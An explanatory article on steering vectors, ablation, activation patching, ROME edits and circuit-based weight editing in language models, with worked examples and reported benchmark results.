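# Coarse and Mechanism-Based Interventions on the Internals of Language Models

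## What does it mean to change a model from the inside, and what makes a change crude?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text, processes it through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers usually change the model's behaviour by rewording its instructions or training it further on new examples. They can also change it from the inside, either by altering the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs or by editing some of its weights, the stored numbers that turn one set of intermediate numbers into the next. Edits to the weights stay in the model, whereas changes to the intermediate numbers last only while someone applies them.

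A coarse intervention is a change that researchers use because it has the effect they want, without an account of the computation behind that effect. For instance, someone might shift a model's internal activity in the direction that separates polite replies from curt ones, see that the replies become more polite, and stop there. To make a mechanism-based edit, researchers first test which parts of the model cause the behaviour and then change only those parts. It is often reasonable to call coarse interventions blunt and mechanism-based edits precise, but bluntness covers several properties, and an intervention can be blunt in one and precise in another.

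### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, covers the parts that people intervene on. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a list of numbers for each one. Each layer then updates that list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, uses 1,600 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions.

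The running activation that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which people also call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If x is the stream for a token as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The blocks only ever add. An activation at any depth is therefore a sum of the token's starting list and everything the earlier blocks have contributed. A researcher can subtract one of those contributions, or add a vector that no block produced, and the later layers will process the result as they would any other activation.

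An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of its weights determine which tokens it draws on, and the rest determine what it copies. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each entry in the list between the two matrices is a neuron, which adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how active it is.

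Heads and neurons are components of the model, whereas a feature is a property of the input or output (that the text is in French, say) that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that some of the directions overlap and a reading along one also picks up traces of others. Superposition is a common explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, though researchers dispute how much it explains.

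A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to find features, which learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns an activation into a list that is typically 16 to 128 times longer, according to Zhang and colleagues, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, though never exactly. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries, which drives most entries to zero. Each remaining entry has a direction in the decoder, and people try to work out what that direction stands for by looking at the texts on which the entry is active.

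Finally, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular computation. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete short film reviews with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Some of its nine attention heads collect the sentiment from the review's adjective and verb and store it at the word "movie". Others read from the adjective, the verb and "movie", and write the result to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Finding which components are causally responsible for a behaviour is called localisation, and it takes far more work than anything else in this section.

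### Making a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed direction that someone adds to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The usual way to get one is by subtraction. One collects prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that do not, runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and takes the difference:

v = (mean activation over the prompts with the behaviour) − (mean activation over the prompts without it)

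Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. If both contain replies to the same customer complaints, polite in one set and curt in the other, the subject of the complaints drops out and politeness remains, along with anything else that differs between the sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the common confounds. If the polite replies are also longer, the "politeness vector" will partly be a length vector, with no sign of this in the arithmetic.

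Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave the method its present form in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, where they showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough to make a steering vector. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", added the difference while the model continued a hateful sentence, and got an affectionate continuation. A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank, added at the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions, against about 2% without it. They named the technique activation addition. Image researchers had been adding "smile" vectors to faces since 2016, and Subramani and colleagues had found steering vectors for language models in 2022, but they had to run a new optimisation for each vector, whereas subtraction takes very little computation.

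But a single pair is a noisy sample, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, and the vector comes from the activations at that letter. Since "A" and "B" produce different activations, they also checked that the activations separated by behaviour and not just by letter. This separation began about a third of the way through the layers. To steer, they scaled the vector by a chosen multiplier and added it at every token after the user's prompt. When asked whether people should eat nothing but dessert, a Llama 2 model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at multiplier 2, and recommended a balanced diet at −2.

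In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made such methods part of a wider programme. They took the differences between paired activations and kept the direction along which those differences varied most (the first principal component). They also argued for working at this level on principle, because they thought circuits explain simple mechanisms well but will probably never explain a whole network. Some networks keep working after entire layers are removed, which is hard to reconcile with a chain of indispensable parts. This gives some reason to doubt that circuits can fully explain a network, but it does not show that a direction gives precise control over anything.

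Different recipes for computing a direction can give similar directions with very different effects. Tigges and colleagues computed a sentiment direction in five ways. In GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the direction from a trained classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and the least similar pair had 0.73. They then tested the five recipes in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, by swapping the value along the direction between positive and negative film reviews. The difference-of-means direction reversed the model's verdict 17% of the time, compared with 54% for a direction trained specifically to reverse it and less than 1% for a random one. The difference of means is still a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it to compute its vectors. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models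 via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a fallback for behaviours that have no natural opposite, subtracting the average over the whole dataset.

### Three operations on one direction

Let r be a direction of length 1 and x an activation. The dot product r·x multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and sums the results. This gives the component of x along r, which measures how much of r the activation contains. There are three standard ways to use this component.

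- Addition: x + αr. This raises the component by α, whatever it was.
- Directional ablation: x − (r·x)r. This sets the component to zero.
- Clamping: x + (c − r·x)r. This sets the component to a chosen value c.

A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and suppose it represents politeness. The activation (2, 1) has a component along r of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The activation (−0.8, 0.6), which might belong to a token in a line of computer code, has a component of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so it contains no politeness.

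| Operation | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | component 2 | component 0 |
| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | (−0.8, 0.6), component 0 |
| Adding 3r | (3.8, 3.4), component 5 | (1, 3), component 3 |
| Clamping to c = 5 | (3.8, 3.4), component 5 | (2.2, 4.6), component 5 |

Adding 3r to the polite activation has the same effect as clamping it to 5, but the two interventions have different effects on the neutral activation. Ablation leaves the neutral activation unchanged because there is nothing to remove. Addition still moves it by 3, and clamping moves it by 5, which is further than clamping moved the polite activation. A high clamp therefore changes activations most when the feature is absent. Zou and colleagues consider it a drawback that a fixed vector is the same for every input. For comparison, they tried computing a new vector for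 each input from the difference between two opposite versions of the same prompt. This gave significantly stronger control but required extra computation each time.

Clamping became widely known through sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and held some of them at set values to see how the replies changed. The best-known feature, as Anthropic describes it, is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, among other inputs. An SAE's encoder gives the feature's current value and its decoder gives the direction, so the encoder's reading replaces r·x in the formula. The two values can differ because the encoder is nonlinear and its directions overlap.

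Some interventions scale a component instead of removing it entirely. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather et al., 2026) removes a fraction β of the component, where β = 1 is full ablation and β = 0 is no change. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer et al., 2026) multiplies a feature's value by a factor between 0 and 2. Like ablation, scaling has no effect where the feature is inactive, because its value there is already zero. Scaling up a politeness feature can therefore strengthen politeness that is already present, but it cannot add politeness to a line of code.

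### Removing a whole component

Researchers also switch off entire heads or neurons, mostly to find out what those components contribute. They have to replace the component's output with something, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses its average over some set of texts. Resample ablation uses the output the same component produced on a different input; Zhang and colleagues call this patching.

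The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input and later layers have come to depend on it, zeroing the head removes this constant part along with the input-specific part, and the model may break for a reason unrelated to the behaviour under study. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but the average may be a value that the component never produces on any single input. Resampling always inserts a value that the component does produce, but that value also carries information about the other input, so the result depends on which input was chosen. Directional ablation has the same weakness as zero ablation on a smaller scale, because zero may be an unusual value along the ablated direction r, as it is when ordinary text has an average component of 2 along r.

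Ablation can also be the intervention itself. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Tang and colleagues, who found neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text and set them to zero. The model then answered in English, even when the prompt suggested otherwise.

### What "crude" covers

People who call an intervention crude may mean that it changes too much of the model. The amount of change is hard to measure because an intervention can spread over layers, tokens and directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes one direction from layer 40 of a model and removes it at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back after a single cut. Zeroing a single attention head changes the model in one place but affects every direction that the head writes to, so it is not obvious which intervention is larger. The choice of tokens also matters. When Tigges and colleagues removed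 the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. It lost 36% when they removed the direction only at the commas, which carry no sentiment of their own but were where the model had stored a summary of the preceding clause.

People who call a change crude may also mean that the push is large. Khan and colleagues add vectors whose length is 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length. In the worked example above, the push is 134%, because 3r has length 3 and the activation (2, 1) has length 2.24. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead compares the push with the change that the activation undergoes naturally at the same place. A steering vector scaled down to the size of that natural change had almost no effect, whereas the usual, much larger version changed the answer in both models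 tested. A push that is large by this second measure can be small by the first, since a natural change may be a tiny fraction of the activation's length. Still, Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text visibly worse, so they restricted the range.

The size of a change and its dependence on the input are separate properties. Adding a small vector to every token of every conversation is indiscriminate, even though the change is small. Directional ablation can make a large change, but only where the activation has a large component along the ablated direction. This doesn't determine which method does more damage. If a politeness direction also partly represents length, ablating it will affect every text in which the length component is strong, including texts that have nothing to do with politeness.

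The evidence behind an intervention determines whether it is coarse or mechanism-based. Zou and colleagues distinguish four tests of a direction: whether it correlates with a property, whether pushing along it changes the behaviour, whether removing it impairs the behaviour, and whether putting it back restores the behaviour. Only the first is purely observational. Yet a direction can pass all four without anyone knowing which heads and neurons write it or read it. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), for example, removing a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion made three language models worse at classifying sentiment, while removing a random direction did not. The paper presents this as evidence about a direction and explicitly not as an intervention on a circuit.

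Evidence about a direction needs good controls, because any large enough disturbance will change something. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction altered the wording of 42 out of 50 completions, but the behaviour under study survived. Removing the fitted direction cut that behaviour from 21 cases in 50 to 9. Khan and colleagues used a stricter control. They removed either a set of emotion directions or random sets of directions from two small Qwen models, adjusting the fraction removed so that both changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in one model, and by 1.10 points more in the other. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, too little to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple tests. So these directions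 do matter for sentiment, but by much less than a before-and-after comparison without the random control might suggest.

### Changing activations and changing weights

Some changes to a model's activations are equivalent to changes to its weights, so activation changes are not inherently cruder than weight edits. A layer computes Wh + b, where h is its input, W a matrix and b a fixed vector called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a steering vector v to the output gives Wh + (b + v), which is the same layer with a different bias. The constant vector v has to go into the bias because a matrix can only transform its input. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that directional ablation, which removes a direction r from the output of a matrix W, is exactly equivalent to replacing W with W − rrᵀW. Someone could make either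 change permanent by editing the weights or bias, and the model would behave just as it did under the activation change.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximate equivalence between small weight updates and shifts in activations. Training shifts that amount to 0.04% of the model's parameters comes within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full retraining. The equivalence holds only to first order and may fail for large changes. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into edits of individual weight components.

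Experiments so far agree with the algebra. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, edits to the weights of one layer, and low-rank updates (weight changes built from two thin matrices) in two mid-sized models. As they increased the strength, all three methods produced similarly shaped curves. The tendency toward the target concept rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, while the ability to produce a sensible answer was best near zero strength and declined on both sides. In image classifiers, *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used SAE features to guide a permanent weight edit that reduced recognition of churches to near zero and left the other classes almost intact. Ordinary steering with the same features did about as well.

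Zhang and colleagues nevertheless rate targeted weight updates as low in side effects and activation methods as moderate, for reasons that have little to do with weights as such. Many weight-editing methods include a training term that penalises changes to unrelated behaviour, and the survey adds that their reliability depends on having found the right components. The better rating therefore doesn't apply to a weight edit with neither safeguard.

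### Efficacy, specificity and robustness

Researchers can compare interventions of any kind on three measures. Efficacy is how reliably an intervention produces the intended change. Specificity is how far it leaves everything else unchanged, and an unintended change is called an off-target effect. Robustness is whether the intervention stays effective and specific on inputs unlike those used to build and tune it.

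Researchers measure efficacy by comparing the model with and without the intervention on held-out examples. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vector for short-sighted choices raised this probability from 0.49 to 0.66 when added and lowered it to 0.44 when subtracted. The sycophancy vector lowered it in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.60 when added and to 0.56 when subtracted. Because people seldom want multiple-choice answers from a model, they also had GPT-4 rate free-form replies on a scale from 1 to 10. Averages can hide a lot of variation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

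Goyal and Daumé III (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* and measure each by subtracting the unsteered model's score from the steered model's. General specificity concerns unrelated abilities, such as fluency, general knowledge and school mathematics. Control specificity concerns behaviour close to the target, where damage is more likely. For example, one vector they study makes a model rely on a document in its prompt over its own memory, so the natural control is whether the model can still answer from memory when there is no document. Robust specificity concerns whether such neighbouring behaviour survives under harder conditions, such as when the document is irrelevant to the question.

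Efficacy can be hard to measure when an intervention damages fluency, because an incoherent reply is hard to score for a trait such as politeness. Xu and colleagues measure the two separately using pairs of opposing answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same restaurant. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures the model's preference for one side, and the sum of the probabilities measures how likely the model is to write an acceptable review at all. If a vector triples the ratio but halves the sum, it has shifted the preference as intended but also made an acceptable review less likely, and a single score could miss one of these effects.

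Controls can also test whether a change in the target behaviour may come from something other than the intended direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares a steering vector with others of the same length, with vectors built from the same prompts with shuffled labels, and with vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. The last comparison is the most demanding, because vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts.

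Testing whether the intended effect is robust requires new wording, new subjects and preferably new models. *SteerCheck* (2026) gathers findings that steering vectors are brittle when prompts shift, that they vary across models and methods, and that taking the activations from a different source can decide whether a vector works. Researchers have studied the robustness of side effects much less. Goyal and Daumé III reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included some check of general ability, one included a proper check of neighbouring behaviour and another a partial one, and none tested whether neighbouring behaviour held up under changed conditions. When Goyal and Daumé III ran that test, they found that vectors for making models trust documents also made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text, even though the vectors had left fluency, benchmark scores and answers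 from memory largely intact.

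## How is an edit aimed at one mechanism made?

An edit aimed at one mechanism starts with a search for the components that cause a behaviour. Most search methods derive from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The edit may then rewrite one weight matrix, retrain a small share of the weights or remove a few features, but it can be no more precise than the search.

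### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains activation patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation, such as the output of a middle-layer MLP, with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. Repeating the test at every layer shows where this information matters.

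Zeroing the same MLP would also remove whatever it contributes to writing English or recognising a statement about places, which patching preserves because the two prompts have those things in common. But patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will find the components that distinguish the two politicians and miss those that make the answer a country, since those do the same thing in both runs. An edit to "the components for political leadership" based on this result will therefore miss some of them.

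Researchers usually measure the output by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model will then lower that answer's score and look like a partial recovery.

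The direction of the copy also matters. Copying from the normal run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one (noising) tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose the right answer requires both component A and component B. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, and the same is true of B, so denoising misses both. Noising detects both because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough by itself, noising misses both because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer.

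Real models contain arrangements of this last kind. When researchers knock out some attention heads, other heads that normally do little take over part of their work. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so a noising test would have shown only 30% of the main head's contribution. If an edit changed only the main head, the backups could likewise restore part of the behaviour that the edit was meant to remove.

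### Following a single connection

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the effect to the connection between two chosen components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". To test whether head A affects the output through a later head B, *Interpretability in the Wild* gives roughly this procedure:

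1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output taken from the altered run and every other head held at its original output. Save what B would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with only B set to that saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Any change in the last run must have travelled from A to B without passing through another head. It may still have passed through an MLP, because the procedure recomputes the MLPs in step 2.

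Path patching can separate two cases that ordinary patching confuses. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the effect. An edit to B would block A's effect in the first case but only adjust it in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method into a formal way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

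### A faster approximation

Activation patching is slow. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, testing k components on n examples takes on the order of n × k runs, and a large model has a great many components and connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if an activation changed slightly:

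estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) · gradient

If the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of an activation, and the corrupted value is 2 units higher, the estimated effect is 1. The whole calculation takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass to get the gradients.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the value moves from normal to corrupted, but often it doesn't. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and they judged the estimates to be about twice too large. But when they ranked connections by estimated effect and kept the highest, they recovered circuits already worked out by hand about as well as slower methods did, and better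 on two of the three tasks. This suggests that a rough estimate can be good enough for ranking. The estimate fails completely where the gradient is zero. This happens if the metric is the distance from the model's own normal output, because that distance is already at its minimum.

A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) makes the estimate more accurate by taking the gradient at several points between the two activations. Researchers used it in 2026 to find the circuit behind refusal. However, EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so the top-scoring ones may not join up into a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a slower method, ACDC, on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that changes the output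 by less than a set threshold. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

### Where a circuit ends

Patching gives every component or connection a score, and researchers include in the circuit those that score above a threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven thresholds per model. Moving one step up or down from the chosen threshold changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three, with little effect on how well it worked across different inputs. The boundary of a circuit therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of threshold.

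Repeating the search can also give a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words of different frequencies and several samples of each. A circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, even though the circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, which would normally suggest different mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that a search samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. An edit confined to one of these circuits may miss parts of the model that can do the same job.

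Weight edits are usually less precise than the search that found the circuit. Changing the weights that produce a head's output affects every later component that reads from that head, including those outside the circuit. Tests of a circuit often have the same problem because they keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just the connections the search picked out. This has raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

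### From causal tracing to a rank-one edit

The best-known early attempt to turn localisation into an edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses three runs. In the first, the model processes the prompt normally. The second adds random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes the right answer less likely. The third repeats the second but restores a single activation to its value from the first run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

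Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the contributions of MLPs and attention separately at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the facts to where the model uses them.

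The result depends on the amount of noise. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent the tokens), and Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer without any help. Noise also produces inputs unlike ordinary text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding noise with swapping in a different name or word, which keeps the prompt natural and provides a specific wrong answer to measure against.

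To write a new fact, ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP. It treats this matrix, W, as a memory that returns an output Wk for each input k. If k is the input at the end of "Space Needle" and v is an output that would lead the model to say "Paris", the edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- k, the key, is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over about 50 short random passages that end with the name.
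- v, the value, comes from an optimisation with the weights frozen. It adjusts the MLP's output until the model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model takes the subject to be.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. It records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys.
- Λ is the gap between the desired output and the current one, v − Wk, divided by a number that makes the edit exactly the right size.

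The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, so the output stays nearly the same only if that number is close to zero.

Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). Then v − Wk = (−1, 2), the denominator is 1, and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

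| Input | Overlap with k | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The input (0, 1) has no overlap with the key and keeps its output. But (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the key and now gives the same output as the key. If that input belonged to another landmark, the edit would have changed that landmark's output as well. The change in an input's output grows in proportion to its overlap with the key.

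C reduces this damage for inputs that occur often. Suppose ordinary text used the direction (0.6, 0.8) heavily, so that C was ten times larger along it than across it. The edit would still send k to (0, 2), but (0.6, 0.8) would now go to about (0.51, 0.98), much closer to where it started. However, (0, 1), which the simpler edit left unchanged, would now go to about (0.64, −0.28). ROME can shift the disturbance from some inputs to others, but it can't avoid disturbing some. It also uses a sample of Wikipedia to determine which inputs matter, and that sample may not represent what people will ask the edited model.

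Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. After each edit to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, both for the edited statement and for rephrasings, and whether the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects. ROME scored 100% on the edited statement and 96.4% on rephrasings. On similar subjects it scored 75.4%, against 78.1% for the unedited model. Fine-tuning one layer also scored 100% on the edited statement, but only 40.4% on similar subjects. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, models edited with some of the rival methods also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, but the model edited with ROME did not.

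Those results are good for a single fact. The edit works in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change the statement that the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle, which needs a separate edit. Human readers found ROME's text less fluent than text from a model edited with a more cautious kind of fine-tuning. The default layer for editing another model, GPT-J, is also based on causal tracing, though *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether tracing predicts where edits work best.

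### Removing features from a traced circuit

Each head or MLP has many functions, so editing one is likely to affect several behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits of SAE features instead. They treated each feature as a component of the model, estimated its effect with integrated gradients, and kept those whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. On a grammar task in Pythia-70M, a very small model, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

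The editing method SHIFT removes features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. Researchers tested it on a classifier trained on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and mostly did. The researchers traced the features it relied on, looked at the texts that activated each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged unrelated to the profession.

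On balanced test data, accuracy at telling the professions apart rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier after the removal raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start (93.0%). This is a strong result because finding the problem required no balanced examples, only someone who could recognise a gender feature on seeing it.

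That is also the method's main assumption, and it can fail if a feature has no clear meaning or the SAE never learned the relevant one. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used left 1 to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained. They included this remainder in the circuit as an error term, which a person can't inspect the way they can a feature. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they also raised the threshold until 86 components were left, and these accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. Using a language model to judge the features may make the method easier to scale. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge in this way, and SHIFT still improved biased classifiers in both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B.

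### Confining an update to the refusal circuit

A developer can also use a circuit to choose which weights to train. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often in one category at a time (crime, hate, health, legal or sexual content) and still answer harmless ones. They paired harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic from a public dataset and used EAP-IG to score how much each component of the MLPs' output matrices contributed to starting the reply with a refusal. They kept the top 15 to 20% of these components, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

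They then trained two copies of the model, one towards refusing and one towards answering, with all other weights frozen. The final model is

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ⁺ and θ⁻ for those of the two copies, and α for the strength. This is the subtraction behind a steering vector, carried out on weights. The edited model then runs like any other, with nothing to add or check while it writes.

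They tested six models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, from the Llama and Gemma families. Their comparisons were ordinary activation steering, conditional steering (which adds the vector only if the prompt looks harmful) and weight steering, which uses the same subtraction but trains all the attention and MLP layers. Averaging their results over the six models and five categories gives:

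| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 23% | 1% |
| Activation steering | 73% | 43% |
| Conditional steering | 60% | 10% |
| Weight steering | 64% | 14% |
| Circuit-restricted edit | 62% | 4% |

Activation steering was the most effective at producing refusals and by far the least specific. The circuit-restricted edit refused about as many harmful requests as weight steering but made fewer than a third as many mistakes on harmless ones. The circuit-restricted edit was weakest where the original models had seldom refused. In the legal category, its refusal rate averaged 33%, compared with 60% for activation steering.

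The comparison with weight steering is the fairest, since Kasliwal and colleagues chose the steering strength to give a similar rate of harmful refusals. But the two methods also differ in learning rate and in the kind of layer they train, so the circuit may not explain all of the advantage. The team ran a better test in two models by keeping the same procedure but editing the lowest-scoring components instead of the highest.

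That edit should have failed if refusal depended on the circuit alone, but in Gemma-3-4B it raised refusals of harmful requests to between 82 and 91%, more than the real circuit achieved in four of the five categories. In four categories it also made the model refuse 13 to 38% of harmless requests. In Llama-3.2-3B the edit was weaker than the real circuit in four categories, and in the fifth, crime, it was stronger but much less specific. So training components that the search ranked as unimportant can also produce refusals. The circuit seems to offer better selectivity, at least in these two models. A randomly chosen set of components would be a useful further comparison.

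Other side effects were mostly small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point in Gemma-3-4B, but by 6 points in Llama-3.2-3B after the crime edit. On a separate benchmark, the crime edit raised Gemma-3-4B's refusals of legal requests from 20% to 80%. Kasliwal and colleagues count this as useful generalisation, but it would be an off-target effect for a developer who wanted to change only one category. The harmless prompts came from a general set, so the low refusal rates don't show how the edited models treat harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Each result also comes from a single training run.

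### Repairing errors in reasoning

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause its mistakes, whereas circuits usually explain how a model gets something right. They collected school-level maths problems that a model failed and grouped them by type of mistake, such as miscalculating an average after dropping the lowest score. The candidate parts were the individual rows of the matrices in every MLP. Each row computes one number.

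With the weights frozen, the search first learns which rows to switch off to make a corrected answer more likely while leaving answers that were already right unchanged. A model writing freely may make errors that a fixed correction doesn't cover, so a round of reinforcement learning then has the model write several answers with those rows off and adjusts the choice of rows to favour the better answers. Finally, the method switches back on any rows that didn't need to be off. The rows that remain off form the error circuit, and the repair retrains only those.

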